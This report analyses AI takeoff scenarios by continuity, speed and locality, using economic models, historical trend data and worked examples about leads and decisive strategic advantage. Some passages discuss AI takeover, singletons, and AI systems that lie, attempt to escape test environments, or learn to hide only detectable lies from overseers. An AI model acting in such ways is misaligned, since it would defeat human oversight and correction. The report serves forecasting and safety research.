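# AI takeoff scenarios by continuity, speed and locality: the eight combinations and which of them hold together

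## What an AI takeoff is and the three questions to ask of it

An AI takeoff is the transition from artificial intelligence of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, loosely describes it as AI going from a minor influence on the world to an overwhelming one, and adds that the criteria for whether it has happened are generally ambiguous. The term covers how the transition unfolds, while forecasters use "timelines" for the question of when it begins.

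A takeoff can easily start late and still be short. Suppose that AI able to transform the economy takes 3 × 10³³ arithmetic operations to train, and that AI better than people at everything takes 10³⁴. Both figures are far out of reach today, so the takeoff might not start for a long time. But a laboratory that can afford the first training run will soon be able to afford the second, perhaps a year later.

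Measuring how long a takeoff lasts requires a defined start and end. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) did much to popularize the word, measured from a system of about human level to one vastly more intelligent than all of present humanity combined. Recent work tends to pick markers closer to what laboratories do. In the model of *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the takeoff begins with an AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every domain, which is well short of Bostrom's endpoint. The paper assumes that this takes 18 months at full speed, with half of a laboratory's computing power going into research on stronger models. It takes that figure from the forecasting group AI Futures Project.

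### Fast and slow by the clock

Bostrom sorted takeoffs by calendar time. As *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, summarises his scheme, a fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. (A takeoff of three weeks has no class.) Behind the classes stands a simple equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

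Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If the AI itself supplies more and more of that effort and improvement does not get harder at the same pace, progress speeds up.

Bostrom cared about the classes because they determine which responses are possible. If a takeoff lasts decades, governments can react to each development and engineers can test one generation of systems before they build the next, but if it lasts a few hours, people have only what they prepared beforehand.

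Later writers kept Bostrom's terms but changed the durations. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) uses "fast" for anything from minutes to a couple of weeks and "slow" for months to years. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal paper on states' duty to regulate AI, has only two scenarios, a slow one that takes years and a fast one that takes months or even minutes. So an 18-month takeoff is moderate for Bostrom, slow in the first paper and hard to place in the second. In this report, "fast" means under two years, so an 18-month takeoff is fast.

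### Two forecasts that the words misdescribe

Defining "slow" and "fast" in months would help, but the terms have a more basic problem. The economist Robin Hanson spent years arguing with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expected a single AI system to improve itself rapidly and overtake everyone. Hanson's side came to be called "slow takeoff", which is a strange label for what he predicted.

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, modelled an economy in which machines can replace workers. At first they take only the few jobs where computers have the clearest advantage, and growth comes mainly from improvements in general technology, whose effect increases in ordinary capital magnify. Once machines can do people's jobs, their owners can add workers as fast as there is demand for them, and the cost of each new worker falls as fast as the price of computers. In the model's steady state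 after that change,

growth of output = (g + s × c) / (1 − k − s)

where g is the growth of general technology, c the rate at which computer prices fall, k the weight of ordinary capital in production and s the weight of computers. Hanson sets g at 1 percent a year and k at 0.5, and lets computer prices halve every two years, which is about 35 percent a year. Before the change computers have a weight of 0.02. Afterwards they also take over the 0.25 that belonged to human labour, and output grows by 45 percent a year. The world economy then doubles every 18 months, where it used to need 16 years. With weights a fifth higher, and general technology adjusted to keep the old growth rate the same, it doubles in under six months.

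These figures depend on machines being able to replace people almost everywhere. If human labour keeps a weight of even 0.05, because customers want some services from a real person, doubling takes 27 months, which is still an enormous acceleration. The model contains no special date on which somebody invents machine intelligence. Hanson expected the world to change quickly, but he saw no reason to expect one project to pull far ahead of the others. That project would have to innovate faster than the whole rest of the world, which is already trying as hard as it can.

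The AI researcher Paul Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles within one year. He expects weaker AI systems to have already transformed the world by the time very powerful ones arrive, so a slow takeoff in his sense would bring larger changes sooner than a fast one would.

A slow takeoff need not feel slow either, as an example from a reply to the essay *a slow takeoff might still look fast* shows. The example assumes that AI is a perfect substitute for human workers, whose output is 100, and that AI output triples every year, from about 1 to 4, 11, 33, 100 and then 300. Total output rises from 101 to 200 in the first four years and reaches 400 in the fifth. If human output also grows a little, the economy completes a four-year doubling before the one-year doubling starts, so the takeoff counts as slow. Yet annual growth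 goes from 7 percent to 100 percent in three years.

### From a dozen definitions to three questions

Christiano and Hanson were using "slow" to deny two different things. When Matthew Barnett, who has written on AI forecasting, asked people what they meant by slow or fast takeoff, their answers were often not what he had assumed. He collected about a dozen definitions, including Bostrom's classes, Christiano's test and Yudkowsky's self-improving system. His list also includes Ray Kurzweil's expectation that AI will follow smooth exponential curves. Eric Drexler pictures a large collection of specialised AI services that improve one another, with no single system at the centre. Tobias Baumann wanted to track the share of economic activity that autonomous AI accounts for instead of using "human level" as a milestone, since AI will pass people in some fields long before others. Barnett also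 included "no takeoff", the view that economic growth never accelerates very much.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah reduced the list to three axes in his summary. The first is locality, or whether a single project far outpaces the rest of the world. The second is how much calendar time the takeoff takes. The third is whether world output continues along its past exponential trend, gradually accelerates beyond it, or breaks from it abruptly. These axes are close to the three questions that organise the eight combinations, but the third works better if it allows measures other than world output.

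The essayist Raymond Arnold later objected to the term "slow takeoff". He had long taken it to mean a takeoff that lasts longer, but many people using it meant a smooth one. He thought a smooth takeoff would, if anything, finish sooner on average, because existing AI helps to build more AI at every stage, whereas in a sharp takeoff nobody seriously applies AI to AI development until near the end. He worried most that policymakers would hear "slow" and conclude that they had plenty of time. He proposed "smooth" and "sharp" instead.

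People use "slow takeoff" to mean different things. For some it lasts more than ten years and for others more than six months, and they measure from different start and end points. Clearer terms would help but wouldn't end the argument. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted under the researchers' direction, concludes that definitions account for only some of the disagreement among forecasters. People with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data still often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk.

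The three questions, then, are these.

**Continuity** is the question of whether progress is smooth or jumpy. Progress is smooth if it stays near its earlier trend, and jumpy if it contains a step worth many years of earlier progress. Measuring steps in years of earlier progress comes from AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can do). If a score has been rising by two points a year and a new method adds forty at once, the step is worth twenty years. Deciding what the earlier trend was takes judgement. World output over the last 10,000 years fits a hyperbola, a curve whose growth rate keeps rising. The industrial revolution is not a break from that curve, though it looks sudden on the scale of millennia. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* calls such trends "continuous,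 but fast", and they count as smooth here.

**Speed.** How much calendar time does the takeoff take? It is fast if it takes less than two years and slow if it takes longer.

**Locality.** Does one project end far ahead of everyone else, or do many actors advance together? A project is a laboratory, company or state programme that develops advanced AI under one command. Its lead is how far ahead of the others it is, measured in months or in capability. Bostrom calls a lead large enough for its holder to dominate the world a decisive strategic advantage.

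### Keeping the answers apart

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) draws almost the same distinctions. It defines takeoff as the move from some lower level of AI capability to a much higher and riskier one, without reference to human level. A takeoff is fast if it happens very quickly, discontinuous if it happens much faster than an extrapolation from history would have predicted, and concentrated if it leaves one actor or group with much more powerful AI than anybody else. That actor could be the AI itself, if humans have lost control of it.

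He then separates all of this from its possible causes. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI that improves AI makes progress accelerate sharply. Many systems and companies could take part in one. Recursive self-improvement is the narrower case in which one system improves itself, then uses its better abilities to do it again. Either kind of feedback can die out, so anyone who predicts an explosion needs to argue that the feedback will continue. A takeoff can also be fast without such feedback. Carlsmith's example is a hardware overhang, a stock of existing chips that a new method could use at once.

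The eight combinations are based on a point he draws from these distinctions, that a takeoff can be fast and still be continuous, with power spread over many actors. Showing that a takeoff will be fast therefore does not establish that it will break with past trends or produce a single winner.

Carlsmith also denies that the danger depends on the answers. His six-step argument about how AI with the wrong objectives could cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 does not assume that takeoff will be fast, discontinuous, concentrated or driven by AI feedback, though he has found that some readers think such a catastrophe requires one of these conditions. He put the probability of the catastrophe at about 5 percent in 2021 and above 10 percent in 2022, and called the 2021 estimate highly unstable.

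A gradual takeoff would give people more warning. Early systems that lie or try to break out of their test environments would provide evidence of the problem while they are still weak enough to correct. Carlsmith agrees, and counts a short gap between the first warnings and highly capable systems as a real disadvantage of rapid takeoffs. But noticing a fault is easier than fixing it. A laboratory that penalises a system for lying may teach it only to avoid the lies that people would detect. More capable systems will also be better at predicting what people can detect, so the warnings could become rarer while the fault remains. Carlsmith argues that the extra time a slow takeoff provides may therefore not be enough.

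### The eight combinations

Two possible answers to each of three questions give eight combinations.

| Combination | In one line |
|---|---|
| Smooth, fast, local | Progress accelerates without a break, and within two years one project is far ahead |
| Smooth, fast, global | Many actors accelerate together and complete the passage within two years |
| Smooth, slow, local | One project builds up a commanding lead over years of steady progress |
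| Smooth, slow, global | AI improves over years or decades in many hands, with no project far ahead |
| Jumpy, fast, local | One project makes a sudden leap and leaves everyone behind, as in Yudkowsky's scenario |
| Jumpy, fast, global | A breakthrough reaches many actors almost at once, and all of them surge |
| Jumpy, slow, local | One project makes a leap and keeps it to itself, but needs years to get far beyond human ability |
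| Jumpy, slow, global | A leap spreads to everyone, and the rest of the passage still takes years |

Anyone building or judging a set of takeoff scenarios has to start by choosing a test for each question, because a takeoff can be smooth by one measure and jumpy by another. The next step is to check whether the three answers in each combination can all be true at once, since a slow takeoff, for instance, gives rivals years to copy a leader. Each combination that passes needs a mechanism and numbers to become a scenario. The last steps are to identify which combinations analysts have worked out and which they have neglected, and to locate the present course of AI among them.

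## Choosing a test for smoothness, speed and locality

A test has to specify what to measure, when to start and stop measuring, and how large a result must be to count. It is best to settle these before scoring starts, because afterwards it is easy to pick whichever test gives the expected answer.

### Smooth does not mean mathematically continuous

Many writers call a smooth takeoff "continuous". Issawiki's *Continuous takeoff* points out that they don't mean this in the mathematical sense, because a continuous function can describe even the most abrupt takeoff. For example, an AI's exam score could climb from 10 to 90 in one afternoon and still pass through every value in between. The performance of the best AI on the market, on the other hand, is mathematically discontinuous, because it improves only when somebody releases a better one, and each improvement is a jump, however small.

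What matters is how large a step is compared with the progress before it. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives a way to calculate this:

size of the jump in years = (new value − last value) / earlier progress per year − years since the last value

Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year. A new version now reaches 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the jump is worth 95 years of progress at that rate. If the earlier trend was exponential, the calculation instead uses the time the old growth rate would have needed to multiply the value by the same factor.

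Subtracting the elapsed time prevents a false positive. If a technology makes no progress for a century and then makes a century's normal progress in a day, the score is zero, because the technology has only caught up with the trend.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of at least 100 years large. It also calls a jump robust if a researcher judged it to be a clear departure from a well-established trend. This judgment matters because when there are only a few scattered data points, a new one will often miss the line drawn through the others. Grace's *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020) examines 37 technological trends and reports ten events that were both large and robust.

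The same proportional improvement can represent very different numbers of years of progress. HMS Warrior, an iron-hulled warship of 1860, was 47 percent larger than the Royal Navy's record holder of the year before. Warships had been growing so slowly that this increase equaled 77 years of growth. AI researchers often track effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by software efficiency. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a tenfold increase equals only one year of progress, and a ten-year jump requires a ten-billion-fold increase.

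The measure also needs an earlier trend. AI Impacts requires at least two previous data points and treats the start of progress on something that was at zero as a separate phenomenon. The first scooter raised the number of scooters from zero, but this doesn't make it a jump worth infinitely many years of progress. The same goes for the first AI to pass a test on which every earlier system scored zero. To find out whether that AI was a jump, a scorer needs a measure on which the earlier systems scored above zero.

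### The curve behind the score

The calculation depends on the earlier trend, which someone has to choose. AI Impacts assumes that a trend is linear or exponential unless it is very clearly something else, and leans toward exponential when in doubt. It uses the average rate between the first and last points of the stretch of data that seems relevant, and reconsiders its choice of trend at every new point. When progress seems to have moved to a faster pace, AI Impacts starts a new trend at the third point, so it takes two surprises in a row to reset expectations.

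The SS Great Eastern, a British passenger ship launched in 1858, shows how much the result of a smoothness test can depend on the choice of trend curve. It measured about 23,000 tons by the old builders' formula, which estimates cargo capacity from length and width, and was far larger than any other ship of the time. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* compares it with the Royal Navy's largest warships, which stand in for the world record. The Great Eastern was 416 years ahead of an exponential trend but 11 years ahead of a hyperbolic one.

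The hyperbola comes from plotting 1 / tonnage³, which falls in a roughly straight line over time. The line reaches zero in about 1869, when the curve predicts ships of unlimited size, so no ship in 1858 could have been more than 11 years ahead of the trend, however large it was. The choice of trend also affects the warships' own record. Their tonnage made eleven jumps of more than ten years if the trend is exponential and none if it is hyperbolic.

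The hyperbola fits the older data well, but it implies infinitely large ships in 1869, and exponential growth is much more common in technology. Choosing between the curves is harder for AI, because AI that improves AI is a reason to expect faster-than-exponential growth. A forecaster who fits a hyperbola that goes to infinity in five years has ruled out a ten-year jump before looking at any evidence. It is safer to fit both curves using only data from before the event and to report whether they give different answers.

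Whether progress looks discontinuous depends on the quantity measured as well as the curve. In *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, Nuño Sempere examined the lengths of ships, and by that measure other ships took 41 years to overtake the Great Eastern. This figure counts the wait for a successor instead of years of earlier progress, but a gap of four decades still looks much less extraordinary than one of four centuries. For AI, the quantities one could measure include effective compute, exam scores, the length of the tasks a system can finish, and the cost of a given piece of work. A new method could easily cause a jump in one of these and hardly move the others.

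### When to start and stop the clock

Takeoff speed can be measured in calendar time, but the result depends on which milestones mark the start and end. Ajeya Cotra, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, finds the usual milestones, AGI and superintelligence, very slippery. She thinks that people who expect AGI within a year or two are disproportionately likely to have a mild version of it in mind. Starting from a weaker system leaves more progress to make before superintelligence, so they seem to predict a slower takeoff than they would if they used the same starting point as everyone else.

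Using a share of tasks can make the start and end marks more definite. The clock could start when AI can readily do 20 percent of the world's cognitive work, weighted by economic value, and stop when it can do all of it. The timing would still depend on which work is counted. If AI learns to do AI research before most other jobs, a clock based on AI research will start earlier than one based on the whole economy.

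The two-year line between fast and slow is an arbitrary convention, so a scenario should state its start, its end and its length in months along with the label.

Calendar time may also be the wrong measure of speed. Bostrom cared about speed because it determines how much people can do in response. *Redefining Fast Takeoff*, a post from a 2019 summer programme for AI safety researchers, proposes measuring the useful safety work people can do between human-level AI and superintelligence. Its main example is a world that reaches human-level AI by simulating people who keep their human values. The simulated people could do an enormous amount of work in a few days, so even a takeoff that short might still be under control. In a more ordinary example, better tools make every computer scientist a hundred times as effective.

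The post suggests counting the safety papers published during the takeoff, or the economic output that humans produce in that time, though it calls both measures anecdotal. A commenter objected that people often achieve far more in a crisis than anyone thought possible, as they did in the Second World War, so nobody can predict how much work they will do in a given period. The commenter added that nobody knows how much work is enough. Both measures are therefore probably unsuitable for forecasting, but they can still help to compare scenarios. For example, if AI tools make safety researchers ten times as productive, they would do as much work in a six-month takeoff as they previously did in five years.

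Tobias Baumann's measure, the share of economic activity that autonomous AI accounts for, avoids the idea of human level but still needs a start mark and an end mark. In the earlier example, human workers produce 100 and AI output triples every year, so the AI share goes from 4 percent to 10, 25, 50 and 75 percent in successive years. The rise from 10 to 50 percent takes two years, which is exactly on the dividing line, while the rise from 4 to 75 percent takes four. The share is also hard to observe. If competition pushes down the price of AI work, the revenue of AI companies will understate how much of the work AI does.

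### Christiano's doubling test

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) contrasts what he calls a fast takeoff, a breakthrough within a small group, with a continuous and more widely distributed acceleration. This contrast combines continuity, speed and locality. His test for a slow takeoff is whether world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. The test leaves out the size of the group but still mixes speed with continuity.

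Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, and doubling in one year requires 100 percent. The test therefore depends on whether the economy spends enough time at the growth rates in between.

Kokotajlo applied the same four-to-one ratio to the past, looking for times when world output doubled in some number of years without having earlier doubled in four times as many. He found one clear case, between 4000 and 3000 BC, because output had never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years. A second, less certain case is the doubling between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. The doubling between 4000 and 3000 BC was slow, since it took a thousand years, but it fails the test because it was abrupt compared with earlier growth. The ratio therefore measures something like continuity, and speed enters the test only through the choice of four years and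 one year.

Christiano's test can disagree with a separate score for continuity, as two invented economies show. In the first, human workers produce a constant 100 and AI output grows smoothly, increasing tenfold every year. When AI output reaches 12.5, total output is 112.5, and a year later it is 225. The economy has doubled in a year after growing by only an eighth in total before that, so the test classes the takeoff as fast, even though AI output stayed on its trend. In the second, AI output triples every year and human output grows a little. AI output grows just as smoothly, but the takeoff is slow.

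In the other economy, ordinary AI doubles world output over four years. Then one laboratory finds a method equal to thirty years of earlier progress, and output doubles again within a month. This takeoff is slow by Christiano's test because the four-year doubling comes first, but it contains an enormous jump.

The test can also give no answer. In Yudkowsky's main scenario, the economy keeps growing at 5 percent a year until AI kills everyone within seconds. World output never doubles in a year, so there is nothing to compare with a four-year doubling.

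### Capability and economic impact

Yudkowsky's scenario is a problem for any test that uses world output as a proxy for AI capability, because capability can rise while output hardly changes. AI may be able to do a job for years before employers reorganise the work, regulators approve its use and customers accept it. A laboratory may also keep its best system for its own research, where it adds almost nothing to measured output.

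Conversely, AI could develop slowly while its economic effects arrive quickly. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* argues that gradually improving AI may have no major economic effect until just before it becomes transformative, because it starts as such a small part of the economy.

World output also depends on what people buy. Suppose people spend half their money on things AI can make cheaper and half on things it can't. If AI cuts the cost of the first half tenfold, a basket that used to cost 100 costs 55. If it cuts the cost ten-thousandfold, the basket still costs slightly more than 50, so a thousandfold difference in what AI can do barely shows up in the statistics.

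Cotra prefers to measure progress in physical technology, such as batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft. She asks how many years of progress at the old human pace these fields would make in each calendar year once AI can do all their scientists' intellectual work. On one view, AI improves its own software for some months while physical technology barely moves, and then centuries' worth of inventions arrive within months or even days. On another, AI also has to automate the physical production of chips and machines, so the acceleration is more gradual, taking years. Many sceptics expect AI to speed up research only modestly, or just to keep it from slowing down.

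Cotra notes that a graph of the AI's cognitive abilities could rise smoothly through all this, but that a graph of physical technology better shows how the takeoff would feel to people outside AI companies. For the eight combinations, continuity and speed should refer to capability, with the economic and physical effects reported separately.

### Far ahead of whom, and in what

Locality needs its own test, because the presence or absence of a jump does not determine it. *Will AI see sudden progress?* (Grace, 2018) says that the world could be taken over without a step change in anything, though this is less likely. A jump also does not guarantee a lasting lead, since others may copy it.

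The simplest measure is a lead in months, or how long the runner-up needs to reach the point where the leader is now. But the same lead in months is a larger gap when progress is faster. A six-month lead means about three times as much effective compute if compute grows tenfold a year, and a million times as much if it grows tenfold a month. Cotra similarly argues that if a six-month lead in AI turns into a lead of centuries in military technology, the country that holds it can probably impose its will on everyone else.

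A capability gap measures the difference directly, for example as a ratio of effective compute or as the set of tasks that only the leader's systems can do. The set of tasks is often more informative, because having ten times the effective compute may matter little if both systems can do the same work, but a great deal if only one can break into the other side's computers.

The remaining option is control of resources. AI Impacts mentions a single entity's share of the world's wealth as one measure that AI might change abruptly. Shares of chips, electricity or military equipment would also work. Resources matter because a project needs computers to run its AI as well as to train it. A laboratory with a slightly better system but a tenth of its rival's chips may get less work done than the rival.

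Locality has no customary threshold like AI Impacts' ten years. Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage is too strict, because a project can be far ahead of everyone without being able to dominate the world. A low threshold is too loose, because some project is always slightly ahead. Anyone describing a scenario should state what the leader can do that the runner-up cannot prevent or match. They should also measure the lead at the end of the takeoff, because a project that is far ahead midway may have close rivals by then.

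Whether a takeoff counts as local or global can depend on the level of comparison. Five companies in one country may be about equally advanced while every foreign company is far behind, so power is spread among firms but concentrated in one country. All of these companies, domestic and foreign, may also depend on a single manufacturer of chips or of the machines that make them, and that manufacturer could decide who trains AI even if it trains none itself. A label such as "global" hides these differences unless it includes the level, as in "global by firm, local by country".

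### One invented case, scored several ways

Suppose effective compute normally grows tenfold a year. A laboratory publishes a system at about human level. Over the next ten months it builds ten more, one a month, each with ten times the effective compute of the one before. It publishes only the last, which is far beyond human ability. At that point, its domestic rivals are one step behind and foreign laboratories are six steps behind.

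The laboratory's staff see every system, so to them the takeoff is a sharp acceleration without a jump. Each step is worth one year of normal progress, or 11 months after subtracting the month it took, which is far below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. Under AI Impacts' method, tenfold a month would also count as the new trend from the third fast step onwards, so the later steps would not be surprising.

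Outsiders see two systems ten months apart, the second with ten billion times the effective compute of the first, so to them ten years of progress arrive in a single step. AI Impacts' dating rule has the same effect, because if researchers know only that some progress happened between 2010 and 2015, they record it in 2015. The group's methodology also requires a fully specified measure to state how the information reaches the observer. Here, that determines whether the takeoff counts as smooth or jumpy.

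The outsiders' jump is also a borderline case. After subtracting the ten months, it equals about 9.2 years of earlier progress, just short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a moderate discontinuity. Forgetting the subtraction gives exactly ten years, which would count. Both figures are large enough to make "jumpy" a reasonable label for what outsiders see, but the label should be reported with the number.

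If the insiders saved a version every week, the steps would be smaller still, each worth about three months, and with enough versions almost any jump would disappear. The scorer therefore has to choose an interval in advance. Comparing finished, usable systems makes more sense than comparing every saved version.

The takeoff lasts ten months by the clock, so it is fast. Christiano's test can't settle its speed on the day of the final release, because the laboratory kept the intermediate systems to itself and the economy may not have changed. If world output doubles during the following year, without an earlier four-year doubling, the takeoff will count as fast by Christiano's test too.

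To test for locality, suppose that being far ahead means having at least a hundred times a rival's effective compute. The leader's domestic rivals are a month behind and have a tenth of its effective compute, so no firm is far ahead of all the others. Foreign laboratories are six months behind and have a millionth of the leader's effective compute, so the leader's country is far ahead of the rest.

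| What is scored | Result | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity, as insiders see it | Steps worth 1 year each (11 months net) | Smooth |
| Continuity, as outsiders see it | One step worth 10 years (9.2 years net) | Jumpy |
| Speed | 10 months | Fast |
| Locality, by firm | Nearest rival 1 month and a factor of 10 behind | Global |
| Locality, by country | Nearest rival 6 months and a factor of a million behind | Local |

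This one series of events fits all four of the fast combinations, depending on the observer and the level. An employee who compares firms would call it smooth, fast and global. A foreign government that relies on published systems would call it jumpy, fast and local. That description is accurate for the government, because it had no warning, even if the laboratory's own charts looked steady.

### Common scoring errors

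- Treating release dates as the dates of progress. The jump shrinks or disappears when somebody adds the unpublished systems.
- Choosing the trend after seeing the event. The fitted curve goes to infinity soon after the event, or the "earlier" trend includes the event itself.
- Moving the start of the takeoff. Two forecasters draw the same capability curve but disagree about how many months the takeoff lasts.
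- Using the economy to measure capability. The score stays the same when a laboratory builds a much better system and keeps it private.
- Changing the level of comparison. One scenario compares companies and the next compares countries, but both carry the same label.
- Letting one answer decide the others. Every fast scenario in the set is also jumpy and local, and the scorer can't name an observation that would change only one of the three answers.

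## Checking whether the three answers can hold together

Each of the eight combinations makes three claims about the same takeoff, and the three may be incompatible. Fritz Zwicky, a Swiss astrophysicist at the California Institute of Technology, developed a general method for finding such conflicts, called morphological analysis, and used it to study rocket engines and to classify astronomical objects. The analyst lists the questions that make up a problem and the possible answers to each, forms every combination of answers, and discards those that cannot exist. Tom Ritchey of the Swedish Morphological Society notes in *General Morphological Analysis* (2022) that an ordinary typology is a small example of such an analysis.

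Ritchey describes the discarding step in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling* (2015). The analyst compares answers two at a time and discards every combination that contains a conflicting pair. This saves a lot of work on large problems, since five questions with four answers each give 1,024 combinations but only 160 pairs. The three takeoff questions have two answers each, which gives twelve pairs and only eight combinations, so here the check takes slightly more work than reading through the list. The check, which Ritchey calls a "garbage detector", is still worth doing because the analyst must give a reason for each judgement, and it is hard to give one about a vague concept.

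He distinguishes three kinds of conflict. A logical conflict follows from the meaning of the words. In a study of Sweden's bomb shelters, the policy of building only in the largest cities contradicted the policy of giving everyone in the country the same quality of shelter. An empirical conflict depends on how the world works. For example, a strategy of preventing the hazard is incompatible with earthquakes because nobody can prevent them, though future technology could change this. A normative conflict depends on what people are willing to accept. Swedish fire chiefs agreed that every rescue service could have specialised equipment for chemical accidents, but thought it bad policy to hand it out without training.

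A normative conflict does not by itself make a scenario less likely. For example, a company is no less likely to get far ahead of the rest of the world in AI because somebody thinks that no company ever should. Whether governments would tolerate such a lead is a prediction about their behaviour, so it belongs with the empirical conflicts.

Zwicky marked each pair as possible or impossible. Ritchey normally uses three marks, and three are enough for takeoffs. A pair of answers is free if both can hold in fairly ordinary circumstances, strained if both can hold only under a further assumption that needs its own defence, and excluded if no assumption would reconcile them.

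Ritchey also warns against treating indirect links as direct ones. Suppose that sudden jumps tend to make a takeoff both fast and local. Fast takeoffs will then often be local, even if speed itself has no effect on locality. An analyst who therefore marks "fast" and "global" as incompatible counts the jump's effect twice and also rules out smooth, fast, global takeoffs, which involve no jump.

### Continuity and speed

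Smoothness limits the size of each step but not how steep the curve can become. Suppose the first tenfold increase in effective compute takes twelve months and each later one takes three quarters as long as the one before. The second then takes nine months and the third just under seven. All the steps together take 48 months, and everything after the fourth fits into the last 15, though physical limits would stop the curve at some point. Each step still equals only one year of progress at the original pace, far short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a discontinuity.

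In *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* (2021), Sammy Martin and Daniel Eth ask separately whether AI capabilities jump around human level for some reason other than AI improving itself, and whether an intelligence explosion follows. They sketch a curve for each of the four possible pairs of answers. In one, AI passes human level without a jump and later accelerates sharply, perhaps after a period of slower growth.

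Smooth progress can also bring powerful AI sooner. Suppose human-level AI requires ten years of research at today's pace. If AI doesn't help researchers until it reaches human level, the work takes ten years. But suppose weaker AI doubles the pace after four years and again two years later. Researchers do four years' worth of work in the first four years, another four in the next two, and the remaining two in six months. They finish after six and a half years.

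The comparison holds the difficulty of the problem fixed, but people who disagree about takeoff usually disagree about the difficulty too. Someone who thinks every improvement in AI is hard to make can consistently expect a smooth takeoff that starts late.

A takeoff can be both jumpy and slow, as long as the jump doesn't cover the whole distance from human level to the far end. If it does, the takeoff is over at once. Martin and Eth allow for jumps that end at human level as well as jumps that begin there. A breakthrough might produce human-level AI fifteen years ahead of trend, for example, and the rest of the takeoff might still take a decade because it depends on new chip factories or on experiments that can't be sped up. Aviation developed in roughly this way. Powered flight went from impossible to possible within a few years, but airlines didn't carry passengers across the Atlantic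 in aeroplanes until decades later.

A slow takeoff needs something to hold back AI that is already as capable as a human researcher. This is true whether the AI arrived smoothly or suddenly, so it is a difficulty for slow takeoffs in general and not a reason to mark this pair as strained.

### Continuity and locality

Martin and Eth think it highly likely that, if capabilities jump around human level, a single project will lead at first, because some project has to find the jump before the others do. Whether it still leads at the end of the takeoff depends on how long its method takes to spread. If rivals need six months to reproduce the method, a five-year takeoff leaves them four and a half years to catch up, but a three-month takeoff ends before they have reproduced it. If the project publishes its method, the delay is little more than the time others need to train their own systems.

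New technologies usually spread, and Christiano explains why in a guest section of Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a guide to Bostrom's chapter on decisive strategic advantage. Like Hanson, Christiano doubts that a small group can innovate faster than the rest of the world, unless its technology is good enough to make up for its size. The group also has a reason to sell its technology, which is worth more when more people use it. Christiano estimates that to outcompete everyone else, a team with a budget of a billion dollars would have to become about 10,000 times as productive, raising its output to the equivalent of ten trillion dollars.

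A commenter called this requirement too strong, since a project could dominate the economy without matching all of it. It might be enough for the project to be stronger than the armies of the northern hemisphere, or to be very good at theft. Christiano answered that a thousandfold increase would still leave the team smaller than the world's militaries. He also thought governments were more likely to confiscate a rich firm's assets than the firm was to rob the world without serious consequences. He granted one exception, which is that if a particular resource, such as the ability to do AI research, suddenly became far more important, a company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources could end up with 90 percent.

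A jump can therefore end with many actors at the same level, but only if the method gets out before the takeoff finishes, which is why jumpy and global are in tension. Grace mentions another way this could happen, in which a company sells versions of its AI to many organisations and each uses its copy for its own purposes. The world's most capable AI would then all have come from one company, but that company would not control what the AI does.

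Some definitions of a jump rule out one that everyone shares. For example, the wiki page *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, by Issa Rice, explains discontinuity as one project suddenly having much more advanced AI than everyone else in the world combined. A shared jump is no longer a contradiction if we test the size of the jump separately from the number of actors who make it.

Rice himself doubts the combination of smooth and local. He finds a decisive strategic advantage without a discontinuity "a little weird to think about" and probably unstable, because a project that had won such an advantage without a large lead in AI could probably produce a discontinuity soon afterwards.

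Grace's guide describes several ways a large gap can open between projects, including an abrupt jump, extremely fast progress, and growth that stays faster than rivals' for a long time. If the leader's effective compute increases tenfold every year and its closest rival's increases fivefold, the gap doubles annually and reaches a factor of 128 after seven years, even though both stay exactly on trend. Grace adds that steadily faster growth is a bit like a jump, because something valuable presumably changed when it began. That may be so, but the change could be something like a larger budget or better management, which wouldn't show up as a step in capability.

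Rice's remark is also about what happens after a project has won. Suppose a project with a fifth of the world's chips achieves dominance through its government's army, then seizes all the other chips. It would have five times as many chips as before, which is worth about eight months of progress at the usual tenfold growth a year, far short of a ten-year jump. The project might find a better method later, but it would have less need to hurry after beating everyone else.

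The remark is right that smooth progress does not by itself put anybody far ahead. Either the takeoff must be fast enough to turn a small lead into a large one, or the leader must grow faster than the rest for years. Smooth progress is therefore hard to combine with one project getting far ahead, though much less so if the takeoff is fast. Kokotajlo argued from historical cases in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that a smooth takeoff can still produce such an advantage, but he later added a note saying that the original argument contained a big mistake.

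### From speed to a single winner

Bostrom connects speed with locality. He expects the takeoff to accelerate after what he calls the crossover, when the AI starts doing much of the work of improving itself. Based on the evidence summarised in *Superintelligence 6*, he thinks the takeoff will probably last years at most. In the past technological races he looks at, the leading project was typically a few months to a few years ahead. If a takeoff takes less time than that lead, the leading project finishes before anyone else begins.

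The argument still works if a second project begins before the leader reaches superintelligence. Because progress keeps accelerating, a project that starts only slightly later can be far behind when the leader gets there. That gap may give the leader a decisive strategic advantage, which it could use to form a singleton, Bostrom's word for a single agency able to make decisions for the whole world.

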